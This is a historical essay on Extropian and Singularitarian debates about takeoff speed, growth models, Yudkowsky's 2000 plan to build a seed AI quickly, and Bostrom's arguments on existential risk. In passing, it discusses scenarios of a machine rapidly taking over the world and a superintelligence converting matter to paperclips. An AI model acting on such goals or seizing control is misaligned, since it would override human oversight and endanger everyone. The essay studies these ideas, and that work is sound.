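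He allowed an exception if advanced nanotechnology and robots came first. Bostrom argued in the same symposium that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology quickly, which would remove much of the delay. Vinge also thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure. The history of business computers is good evidence of how slowly people reorganise, but it is weak evidence about factories that machines design and run.

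### Vinge's answer on timing

Vinge replied to More by pointing to his earlier answer to Bostrom, which repeated the evolution analogy from his 1993 paper. In a message to the list, Hanson called timing the central issue. He wrote that most people would accept that almost anything might happen in a billion years, but Vinge thought it likely within a few years. Hanson then restated the analogy as a claim he could check, that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up.

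History seemed to contradict this. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, but it had hardly accelerated in the twentieth century, when processors became vastly faster. Finney answered that computers still did too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, and that their share would soon exceed the human share. Hanson replied that even if total computing power were what counted, and kept growing at the usual rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would be extraordinary, but he was not sure it was fast enough to fit Vinge's idea of a singularity.

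Vinge never supplied the detailed argument that Hanson wanted. When he ranked the possibilities that September, he put a "very hard takeoff" first. He put no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. He also wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

### Evolution or economics

In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about the step to superintelligence "the best objection raised" and answered it with a mechanism. Each time a seed AI, a program that can redesign itself, made an improvement, it would become a little more intelligent, and that extra intelligence might or might not be enough to find the next improvement. Yudkowsky therefore expected progress to come in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks" rather than steadily. He expected the worst bottleneck when the program had to understand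 its own architecture, followed by a rapid rise past human intelligence.

He thought the size of the rise would depend on spare computing power. The first crude seed AI might need a hundred times as much computing power as a brain. If it then rewrote itself to run as efficiently as a brain, its old intelligence would take up 1 per cent of the hardware, leaving the other 99 per cent free. But if its programmers had made it efficient from the start, the AI would have little computing power to spare and might stay at the human level for years, though he thought no more than ten. He conceded that human intelligence might mark a universal bottleneck, since people are all stuck at about the same level.

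Hanson asked what these conclusions rested on, if not a comparison with other ways intelligence had grown. Yudkowsky replied that evolution improves people from outside, whereas a seed AI improves itself, which nothing in nature does. But he also used evolution to support his case, saying that species stay much the same for ages and then change in a sudden leap, as with the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe.

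Hanson disputed both points. He argued that cultures already improve themselves, because adults can choose to change what they teach the young. He also argued that the leap to modern humans had raised the rate of growth, not the level, since the number of Cro-Magnons did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years. And he doubted that AI had advanced through a handful of great insights. If it had, someone could write them all on one page, and anyone who read it would program AI nearly as well as the experts. Douglas Lenat, whose self-modifying program EURISKO had impressed Yudkowsky, had concluded that most of the big insights were already known and was now collecting huge numbers of small facts in a database called Cyc.

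Hanson's point about small facts has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. Modern language models do depend on an immense amount of detailed knowledge, but they acquired it in months through training on text, without people entering it by hand. Progress that depends on many small pieces therefore need not be slow.

In June 1999 Yudkowsky summarised the disagreement as a choice between two comparisons. If the singularity resembles the technological advance from 1000 to 2000, he wrote, the result is strong feedback and shorter doubling times; if it resembles the evolutionary step from Neanderthals to Cro-Magnons, the result is "ultra-feedback and unknowability". He favoured the evolutionary comparison, but not consistently. In September 1998 Hanson had sent a list of possible comparisons, from the growth of cities to the domestication of animals, and asked which were relevant.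 "None, of course," Yudkowsky answered. He called all reasoning by analogy worthless, including the analogies that supported him, and said that the real reasons required technical knowledge.

This made his position very hard to test, and Hanson asked for numbers. Machines were already billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, so "a billion times human power" did not mean much by itself. Hanson proposed measuring a mind's intelligence by the income it could earn, and the speed of change by economic growth. Yudkowsky said he neither knew nor cared about economic growth, but he proposed no other measure of speed.

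### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson was working on a forecast of his own. In June, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had suggested that historical trends might lead to explosive growth in about a century and a half. On 11 September, in the middle of the debate with Yudkowsky, he completed the first version of another paper. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated two million years of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth. The revised version of May 2000 gives these figures:

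| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The surprising date for industry reflects how Hanson joined the modes together. If x and y are the outputs of an old mode and a new one, he took the total to be

$$\left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}.$$

The higher the value of a, the more abrupt the change. The best fit was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming. On this account, the world of 2000 was still partway through the Industrial Revolution, which is why its economy doubled in about 15 years rather than six.

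Each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the last. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and Hanson thought it might come within a century. At two weeks per doubling, output would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but he based it on very little evidence. There have been only two jumps between economic modes in history, and he added a third by counting the earlier growth of animal brains. He had also fitted the same data almost equally well with a sum of four exponentials, which put the next doubling time anywhere from about eighteen days to four years.

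The forecast makes Hanson look less sceptical than he is usually taken to be. In September 1998 he reminded the list that he had never said the singularity wouldn't happen, only that nobody had argued for it coherently. When he revised the paper, he told subscribers in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000) that he "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century. He and Yudkowsky could both imagine the world changing beyond recognition within a year, but they disagreed about whether the whole economy would speed up together or one machine would advance far faster than the rest.

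### More and Kurzweil in 2002

Kurzweil expected progress to accelerate without a break, and he modeled this in his 2002 exchange with More. In the model, knowledge of how to build computers (W) grows at a rate proportional to computing power (V), so dW/dt = V. Kurzweil first assumed that V rises in proportion to W, which gives exponential growth. He then added the exponential rise in spending on computers and got a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, becoming enormous but never infinite.

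Moravec had told Kurzweil in 1999 that this was too cautious, because separate innovations multiply. A method that halves the work and a chip that doubles the speed together give four times the result. Computing power should then rise exponentially with knowledge, and both become infinite on a definite date. Kurzweil thought this too optimistic, and Moravec agreed that new ideas often make old ones obsolete. Moravec then looked for the weakest assumption that still led to infinity, and was surprised to find it between V = W and V = W². For powers of W, any exponent above 1 is enough. This is the boundary in the earlier equation, where V = W corresponds to d = 1 and V = W² to d = 0. Kurzweil concluded that a "rather subtle difference in our assumptions" separated a singularity in which growth becomes infinite from one in which it is rapid but finite.

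Max More thought the equations might describe how fast people invent things but not how fast they use them. He advised companies on change, and had seen projects with good software fail because nobody had altered the staff's incentives or working methods. Electricity and the telephone had taken decades to spread. He expected different parts of technology and society to advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster". Kurzweil answered that people were adopting each new technology sooner than the last, and that two world wars and the Depression had barely affected the trend.

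More admitted that he could not model these delays, which might amount to two years or twenty. He also expected them to shrink as information technology spread through the economy, bringing events closer to Kurzweil's curves. By the end, Kurzweil estimated that their dates for the singularity were only about five years apart.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In June 2008 Hanson presented the growth modes to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Econlib (2008) quotes his forecast that growth might speed up 60 to 250 times, so that the economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter times better fit the six-year doubling time in the earlier paper.

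That winter Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared, and their posts later became a book. They agreed that machine intelligence was coming and would matter a great deal. As Hanson recalled in *When Is “Soon”?*, they disagreed about what Yudkowsky called "foom", a scenario in which an apparently harmless machine in a basement grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Hanson thought developers would trade and copy improvements, as companies already do, so no single project would get that far ahead.

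Yudkowsky drew a new comparison with the origin of life. One reader of *The First World Takeover* summarised him as arguing that nobody could have predicted life by extrapolating from the previous nine billion years, and that almost everything outside one small tidal pool was irrelevant to how it began. The example shows that a local event can change everything. But life then took billions of years to spread and develop, so it is a poor guide to how much could change over a weekend.

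He also returned to Moore's law, and this time he agreed with Hanson about ordinary computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he imagined giving Intel's engineers much older or much newer computers, and guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen with the older machines or seventeen with the newer ones. The engineers did most of the work in their own minds, which a faster desktop computer didn't change. This answers Sullivan's objection of ten years earlier. If the loop between chips and their designers had been weak because people were part of it, its steady history is little evidence of how a loop without people would behave.

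To make progress, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that each side draw curves showing how much extra ability a given investment of thought would produce, and say which curves history had already ruled out. In the simple equation, this means asking for the value of d. Hanson had wanted something similar in 1998.

Whether ability appears to grow exponentially can depend on the unit used to measure it. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy cited chess as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in a straight line while computing power had grown exponentially for over thirty years. But a 100-point Elo lead means winning 64 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo points is exponential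 growth in the odds of winning.

### AI research by AI

By 2026 AI systems were doing some of the research that the Extropians had argued about. An early example of AI speeding up its own development came in May 2025, when Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had sped up one of the calculations used in training Gemini by 23 per cent. This shortened the training as a whole by only 1 per cent because the rest of the process was no faster, a limit More would have expected.

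People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by the evaluator METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved greatly since, but the trial remains a good reason to prefer measured results to impressions.

Even knowing exactly how much of the research machines do would not reveal how fast it was going. If machines do a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. That is only 1.33 times as fast when s is 25 per cent, but ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent. More's slow parts would therefore hold research back for most of the way, and something like Yudkowsky's snap could still happen at the end. By the same arithmetic, if experiments take up a tenth of the time and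 machines cannot speed them up, research never goes more than ten times as fast.

Choosing what to work on may be one of the slower parts of research. AlphaEvolve can work only on problems where a program can score each attempt, and the value of a research question is much harder to score.

In 2026 the world economy was still growing by only a few per cent a year, so Hanson's next growth mode had not begun. But events so far also count against Yudkowsky's machine in a basement. The most capable systems came from large companies with enormous amounts of hardware and close rivals, as Hanson expected. Machines also overtook people in one field after another over a period of years, which counts against Yudkowsky's 1998 prediction that the snap would begin below human intelligence and pass it rapidly. None of this rules out a later snap, because the systems still needed people to train their successors.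 It also doesn't settle the value of d, because spending on hardware was rising at the same time as the machines' abilities. The better test will come when the speed of progress no longer depends on people. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

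## The Singularitarian argument for hurrying

In 1999 and 2000 Yudkowsky tried to turn belief in the singularity into a programme of work, so that people would try to change its date and speed rather than only argue about them. The programme had its own mailing list, statement of principles, technical plan and nonprofit institute. He adopted an existing word, "Singularitarian", for the people who would carry it out.

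### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, who coined many of the Extropians' words, came up with "Singularitarian" in 1991. The *Lexicon of Terms*, a copy of the Extropians' glossary, gives his original meaning as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". The word was slow to catch on. Ten years later, More (2001) mentioned it among the obvious terms still missing from the Extropy Institute's own list of definitions.

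Yudkowsky later recalled, in a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, that Plus "didn't do much with" the word "Singularitarian". When Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus agreed. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, then redefined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and "who works to that end". He rated helping when a chance turned up at 25 per cent, looking for chances at 50, and planning and creating them at 80. Vinge expected the singularity but was uneasy about it, so he met Plus's definition but not Yudkowsky's.

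Not everybody liked the name. In September 2000 Smart asked for a vote on changing it to "Singularians", and John Grigg, a subscriber to the Extropians' list, proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky told Grigg to wash out his mouth with soap. The word's meaning later moved back towards Plus's. According to *Singularitarianism*, by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, some people now apply the word to anyone who predicts a singularity, and Yudkowsky has suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

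### The list of 1999

In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians on 5 April that he had created a separate mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". He admired the Extropians, who at their best threw off "sparkles of concentrated future shock". But he had heard complaints that members of their list rarely discussed what to do now, that none of them had the resources to do anything, and that too many of the messages were poor.

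He therefore approved each new member himself. He wanted internet tycoons, science fiction writers and AI researchers, and thought the movement was "rather oversupplied with brains relative to money". Enthusiasts who could offer only their spare time had to meet the strictest standards of intelligence and good manners, while any millionaire who "might" be interested could join.

Yudkowsky also restricted argument. Most messages were to be announcements. A member could post an article, another could respond, and the author could answer, but the exchange then had to stop or move elsewhere. Members could write that "Singularitarians think" something only after a vote had shown at least 80 per cent support for it. The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of "whether a future is desirable in principle", although members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific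 proposal. Yudkowsky referred anyone who wanted to debate these subjects back to the Extropians.

The people keenest to build a superintelligence had now agreed not to discuss among themselves whether it would be good. A working group can reasonably refuse to reopen the question of its purpose at every meeting, and the Extropians' own list discouraged debate about whether death was bad. But it is much less obvious that a superintelligence would be good than that death is bad.

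### The Principles and the Plan

Yudkowsky published two long documents, the Principles and the Plan, on 1 January 2000. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives that date for version 1.0 of the Principles, and Yudkowsky (2000) announced the Plan in *SITE* that evening.

Four of the nine Principles define a Singularitarian. A Singularitarian must believe in the singularity, work for it, treat it as a natural event that people cause with technology, and want it for everybody. Yudkowsky used the last condition to exclude a type of person he had met on the Extropians' list, who hopes to be the first person uploaded and to leave the rest of humanity behind. He compared Singularitarians to libertarians, who advocate liberty for all and not only for themselves. Under this condition, a Singularitarian could still believe that the singularity would exterminate humanity, provided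 they expected to die too.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) worked backwards from a finished seed AI to set out fourteen technical stages. He didn't think one team could write such a program on any realistic budget, so he wanted to create an industry that would do most of the work.

The industry would start with help for programmers. People have a part of the brain for seeing but none for reading code, so Yudkowsky compared a programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI that understood code could find bugs and cut the cost of software. By his figure, information technology took half of American capital spending, so companies would have good reason to adopt and improve such an AI. Volunteers would develop its core as open-source software, which anyone can read and change. Every improvement would also bring the AI closer to understanding its own code. Finally,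 a research team would run the seed AI on rented supercomputers.

A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and the final project. Yudkowsky guessed that it needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. In case governments were hostile, he thought the project should keep copies of its work abroad and be ready to move to Australia or even China. He thought it might also have to go underground.

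Much of the technology existed only in his notes. He had half a megabyte of them on Flare, the programming language that came first, but no finished design, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware". The first AI in the series was "simply an idea". His commercial reasoning was better, since programming help did become one of the first large markets for AI in the 2020s. However, the systems that provided it were neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and code, rather than assembled from the hand-written modules he had in mind.

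### Why 2010

The Plan's target date for finishing was 2010, or preferably 2005. Yudkowsky wrote that this was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, above all nanotechnology. An appendix gives his reasoning and compares technologies by their CRNS ("current rate, no singularity") dates, each of which also assumes that none of the other technologies has arrived to help.

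| Technology | CRNS date | Years behind nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier | – |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for rationality | 2015 | 5 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 | 10 |
| Headbands linking brain and computer | 2020 | 10 |
| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading | 2040 | 30 |
| Uploading for nearly everyone | 2060 | 50 |

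He thought a determined effort could make up ten years but not thirty, which ruled out uploading. He chose AI because money and effort could speed it up more easily, even though re-engineered adults look like a better choice on dates alone.

His estimates also explain why he preferred 2005 as the target date for AI. An earlier version gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and even odds of arriving by 2012. If the remaining probability is split equally between early and late dates, and the points are joined by straight lines, nanotechnology has about a 37 per cent chance of arriving before an AI finished in 2010 and a 12 per cent chance of arriving before one finished in 2005. He had since moved the date for even odds to 2010, which gave an AI finished that year only about an even chance of arriving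 first.

The appendix also contains a rule for choosing between actions, which he called navigation. The value of an action is the value of each possible future, weighted by how likely the action makes it:

$$V(A) = \sum_F P(F \mid A)\,V(F).$$

In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the singularity. Another has a 20 per cent chance of leading to war and a 45 per cent chance of leading to the singularity. He didn't work out which is better. The first action leaves a 20 per cent chance that neither has happened yet, and the second leaves 35 per cent. If the singularity is worth 100, war 0 and an undecided future R, the actions score 50 + 0.2R and 45 + 0.35R. The second is better when R is more than about 33, so his case for haste needed an undecided future to be worth less than about a third as much as the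 singularity.

Yudkowsky thought an undecided future must eventually end in one of the two ways, so R is its percentage chance of ending well. Buying time is therefore worthwhile if that chance is better than one in three. In March 1999 he had put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30 per cent. With R at 30, the actions score 56 and 55.5. He had another rule for results this close: when small changes in the figures alter the advice, "navigation is the wrong skill for making the decision".

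He therefore had to show both that humanity would eventually face the choice and that the odds would get worse while people waited. Only his argument about the race with nanotechnology showed the second point.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for hurrying in the two documents comes down to five claims:

1. People are dying every day, and delay adds to their number.
2. Nanotechnology may destroy humanity before superintelligence arrives.
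3. A superintelligence could put a stop to both.
4. It would choose to do so.
5. A small group can make it arrive sooner.

Yudkowsky argued for hurrying because people were dying every day, 150,000 by his figure, or about 55 million a year. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to "stay that way right up to Apotheosis", his word for the best outcome.

Extropians could have objected that cryonics already gave them a way to wait. If it works, Daniel, the imaginary subscriber with a cryonics contract, loses little from a thirty-year delay. Yudkowsky could have replied that hardly any of the 150,000 had such a contract, and that Ruth's mother didn't either.

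A more serious objection is that hurrying may kill people. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so each percentage point of extinction risk was equivalent to 60 million deaths, slightly more than the number of people who die in a year. A year's delay would save lives if it reduced the risk of extinction by just one percentage point, even without counting people not yet born. Yudkowsky replied to proposals for delay that humanity would face the same options later, and that the coercion needed would drive the research into secret laboratories, probably those of rogue states or terrorists. This is a fair argument against bans, but it doesn't apply to researchers who decide to take longer over their own work.

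He also weakened the premise himself. In a section of the Plan on surviving a nanotechnological war, he ranked the survival of the species above that of individuals, "including ourselves". By that ranking, 55 million deaths a year are a reason to hurry only if hurrying doesn't make extinction more likely.

**Nanotechnology may come first.** Yudkowsky expected several organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as quickly as they could and use them immediately, for blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limits that helped to prevent war for forty years, and that the new weapons would lack those limits. He admitted that he found it hard to picture in any detail how the world would descend into war.

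People on the Extropians' list had been disputing this for a year. In January 1999 he predicted that researchers at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, or at Drexler's Foresight Institute would naively publish what they knew, and that someone would then use it to reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines. Billy Brown answered that the Foresight people had thought hard about how to avoid this. In March another subscriber, den Otter, accepted the danger but thought some people could escape it in space. Yudkowsky disagreed in an August 1999 message, *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*. He expected that the American government would confiscate the technology and that a dictatorship or a war would follow, and he couldn't see where the lunar colonies would come from. But a few months later he proposed in the Plan that people design "survival stations" in space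 ahead of time. If anyone survived in one, he wrote, somebody would eventually build an AI. A successful station would therefore remove the deadline, and the daily deaths would be the only remaining reason to hurry.

Another subscriber asked why nanotechnology should not be open source too, so that no single government or company would have exclusive control of it. Yudkowsky could have answered that publishing a weapon's design makes the weapon available to everyone.

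Others shared his alarm. In April 2000, Wired (2000) published an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might end the human race. Toth-Fejel (2000) replied in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* that people would most likely "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes".

Yudkowsky said he would do nothing to oppose nanotechnology, even though his argument treated it as the threat. A subscriber objected in 1999 that the race was "way too important to worry about good sportsmanship". Yudkowsky's reply, in the Principles, was that a ban would leave the technology to outlaws, and that fear of one invention would spread to all of them, including AI. Other transhumanists thought AI was the invention that would kill everybody, so a campaign against nanotechnology would invite one against his own work. He also admitted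 that AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. He was willing to restrict the spread of dangerous technologies but not their development.

So he believed that nobody could slow nanotechnology and that a few people could speed up AI. These beliefs are compatible, because a single group can advance a technology, but slowing it requires nearly everyone to cooperate.

In March 2000, Yudkowsky even asked for some nanotechnology sooner. He told someone trying to prevent a nanotechnological war that the task was hopeless in the long run, and asked them to hold the war off until a couple of years after the first nanocomputers and to get those computers built as fast as possible (Yudkowsky 2000). He needed at least 10¹⁷ operations a second to run a well-designed AI. He wanted about 10²¹ to make up for a poor design by brute force, which would be enough for a hundred times human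 capacity at a hundred times human speed.

Yudkowsky's deadline turned out to be wrong. He had started from Drexler's date of 2015, quoted in a 1995 magazine article, and moved it earlier after reports of breakthroughs and new investment. By December 2026 nobody had built an assembler, and AI was far ahead of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky could not have known this in 2000, but he had based his argument for hurrying on the part of the forecast he knew least about.

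A superintelligence could stop both. The Plan's goal was at least one greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". Whether a mind would gain that power in time depends on takeoff speed. If an AI matched human ability in 2010 but took a few years to become that powerful, as it might in More's surge, winning the race by a year or two would not prevent a war in 2012.

Finney raised the doubt in August 1999, after Yudkowsky had called a fairly large share of the list naive technophiles who thought they could take "controlled sips from a tidal wave". Finney pointed out that many of them did not accept the scenario of a runaway AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly meant people who expected nanotechnology to bring them luxuries. Finney's point mattered more than the insult because someone who expects a slow takeoff has little reason to think that AI would arrive in time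 to help.

The argument for hurrying assumes that a superintelligence would act well. Yudkowsky thought that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that only a superintelligence could have a conscience. This shows at most that it might be kind. In July 1999 a subscriber was surprised that so many fierce individualists were eager to "throw themselves at the mercy of some machine", and proposed uploading everyone in the project at the same moment instead. Yudkowsky answered that uploading would come decades too late, but his reply gave no reason to expect mercy from the machine.

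His boldest answer was that kindness might not be essential. He wrote in the Principles that even if people knew any superintelligence would exterminate them, creating one might still be a goal all of humanity could share, because dying to make something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. He did not find this prospect attractive, only better than some others. But most people would surely choose old age, and he had no way of knowing that what replaced them would be better. The answer also conflicts with the first premise, since a person who wants to save 150,000 lives a day can't be content with an outcome that kills everyone.

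By April 2001, when Yudkowsky revised the Principles, he was no longer certain that a superintelligence would be extremely ethical. He still thought it probable, but marked as unknown whether its ethics would amount to kindness and love. Gordon Worley, another Singularitarian, had stronger doubts. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, he considered it very likely that an AI built at that time would be unfriendly, stupid or evil, and wanted the singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". He believed the danger was falling every year. A critic could take this as a reason to wait, but Worley replied that the same research brought the singularity closer and made it less dangerous. That holds only if work on safety keeps up with work on ability, a problem that soon became Yudkowsky's main concern.

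**A small group can make a difference.** One of the rules in the Plan's appendix comes from Clemmensen, who thought the existing system was good enough to reach the singularity and that no moderate change to it would speed up or delay the event by much. Yudkowsky took this as advice to stay out of politics. But an institute with two programmers is also a very moderate change, so by Clemmensen's rule it should hardly affect the date.

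Critics could also point to the record of AI research. In October 2000 Andrew Lias complained that the field had repeatedly embarrassed itself with over-confident dates, and Eugene Leitl quoted him with approval. Yudkowsky had an answer to this kind of doubt in his theory of navigation, which held that an action's importance depends on how far it shifts the odds, not on how good the odds are. If the future of humanity was at stake, raising its chances by one percentage point was worth devoting a career to. This answer works only if the group knows whether it is raising or lowering the odds, because a project that brings an unfriendly machine closer also has a large effect.

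### The Singularity Institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. According to the encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Atkinses funded it, and its original aim was to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky had written in the Plan that he was "extremely reluctant" to act as founder, because he thought he lacked the personality for it and wanted to write the AI. He became a research fellow and Brian Atkins a director.

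That September, Natasha Vita-More, a prominent Extropian artist, asked whether the institute meant to do research on the coming singularity or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that its founders had refined their analysis until one course of action was clearly the most promising, and that time was valuable.

By then the strategy had changed. In a note added to the Plan, Yudkowsky explained that the institute's creation had made much of it obsolete. The AI industry might be unnecessary. The institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source, and a private team would build a seed AI in three stages instead of the fourteen he had described. His reason was that he now understood seed AI better, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. If the problem proved harder than he now expected,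 the institute could fall back on the old strategy.

In September 2000 a subscriber compared this approach to the old boast that "my nerds are smarter than your nerds". The reply was that the real question was "whether we can win". The subscriber then asked why a "small huddle of brilliant people" working in relative isolation should do better at something so urgent than a larger and more open effort. Yudkowsky had made the same case in January, when he wrote that a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" on a realistic budget. In July 2001 he said that the institute might still share some of its programming tools but not the AI. He had cited Eric Raymond, the best-known advocate of open source, in favour of the method in the Plan, but he explained that he had since read Raymond and learned that it suits only certain kinds of project.

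## The arguments for patience

Transhumanists who did not share Yudkowsky's hurry had two different reasons for patience. Some, like More, trusted ordinary progress to carry people past human limits and did not think that any single invention would settle everything. Others thought superintelligence might come soon and wanted to hold it back until somebody knew how to make it safe. Neither group wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, but proof that it would be kind would make the second group want it at once and would change little for More.

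### More's principles

More's Extropian Principles, the movement's creed, never called for slower progress. In version 2.6, of January 1996, More wanted to "sustain and quicken" the advance of intelligence, and he asked Extropians to support research on ageing, computers, nanotechnology and much else. He was patient only in the sense that he placed his hopes in many kinds of progress. Readers could start improving themselves immediately, with anything from drugs and better software to meditation, regardless of when a superintelligence arrived.

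He criticized people who merely waited. He called the right attitude "dynamic optimism" and contrasted it with passive faith, the confidence that "an external force, whether God, State, or extraterrestrials, will solve our problems". He did not list superintelligence, but the criticism would also apply to people who merely waited for one, though not to Yudkowsky, who was trying to build it himself.

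More posted a draft of version 3.0 of the Extropian Principles on 4 September 1998, two days before Hanson's open debate on the singularity began. In his announcement, *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), he said he wanted to tone the style down a little to make it feel "more sober". "Boundless Expansion" became "Perpetual Progress", "Dynamic Optimism" became "Practical Optimism", and an "unlimited" lifespan became an "indefinite" one. He also changed his 1996 claim that longer lives "will" foster wisdom and restrain recklessness to say that they "may".

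More also removed the singularity from the passage on optimism. The 1996 version had described technology as accelerating towards a singularity "in the eyes of some of us", and in 1998 he kept only the acceleration. He may have cut the singularity because he now expected a surge instead. Another possible reason is that, as he says in the new preamble, he deliberately left out particular beliefs and technologies.

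Version 3.0 also contains the phrase "radical in intent but cautious in approach", which More applied to social institutions, where reforms often have unintended effects, and not to superintelligence. On technology, both versions favour "careful and cautious development" but warn against timidity. Five years later, in *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) still wanted people to avoid both complacency and recklessness. This advice is sensible but too general to help anyone decide whether to build a superintelligence by 2005, because Yudkowsky and his critics disagreed about which course was reckless.

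### Affording a late date

Cryonics gave Extropians a more personal reason not to hurry. More's 1996 principles included "biostasis", a general term for preserving people until medicine can revive them, as an interim measure against death. Anyone who trusted it had less to fear from a late singularity, because they could expect to be revived even if they died before it arrived.

How inconvenient a later singularity would be for a cryonics subscriber depends on the probability that cryonics works. Imagine a subscriber who has an even chance of living until 2040 and no chance of living until 2080. If revival is 90 per cent likely to work, delaying the singularity from 2040 to 2080 lowers the subscriber's chance of seeing it only from 95 to 90 per cent. If revival is 5 per cent likely to work, the chance falls from 52.5 to 5 per cent. Two people with identical contracts could therefore feel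 very differently about the same forecast if they disagree about how likely revival is to work.

Even a believer had some reason to prefer the earlier date, because a company has to keep its patients frozen throughout the wait. If cryonics companies failed at a rate of 1 per cent a year, about a third of the patients would thaw over an extra forty years.

Life extension is a more dependable way to make waiting easier, because the person doesn't have to die first. It also gives people more to lose, so someone who expects to live another thousand years should be more willing to wait thirty years for a safer machine than someone who expects to live another twenty.

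### From park benches to existential risk

In a 1998 comment for Hanson's symposium, Bostrom set out, almost in passing, the main idea behind the demand for safety. He rejected the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent being would rebel against its makers and choose some worthy goal of its own. He thought a superintelligence would keep whatever fundamental values it started with. He saw nothing implausible about one whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build it.

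In his 2002 article *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom warned that someone might build a destructive superintelligence by accident. In one example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator to do so. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He proposed that people try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by holding back dangerous ones and speeding up those that offer protection.

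The next year, Bostrom (2003) used paperclips instead of park benches as his example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the designers would have to specify the machine's original motivations, and get them right, because it might become too powerful for anyone to stop. But like Yudkowsky, he thought that a superintelligence could protect humanity from nanotechnology, and he judged that the overall risk would be smallest if people built one with great care and as soon as possible.

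### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the best-known argument for putting safety before speed, though he began with what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. The stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars, that a civilisation could extract 10⁴² operations a second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. Dividing the total by the needs of one mind gives

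$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

minds running at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubted that a computer could support a person, he did the sum again with ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss was still more than ten trillion lives a second.

These figures seem to make a second's acceleration worth more than any charity. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that colonisation would last L years, and that a delay of d years raises its chance of happening by one percentage point, to P. The delay is worthwhile if

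$$\frac{d}{L} < \frac{0.01}{P}.$$

If L is a billion years and P is close to 1, d can be as long as ten million years, which is Bostrom's figure. If P is one half, d can be twice as long. With P close to 1, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion.

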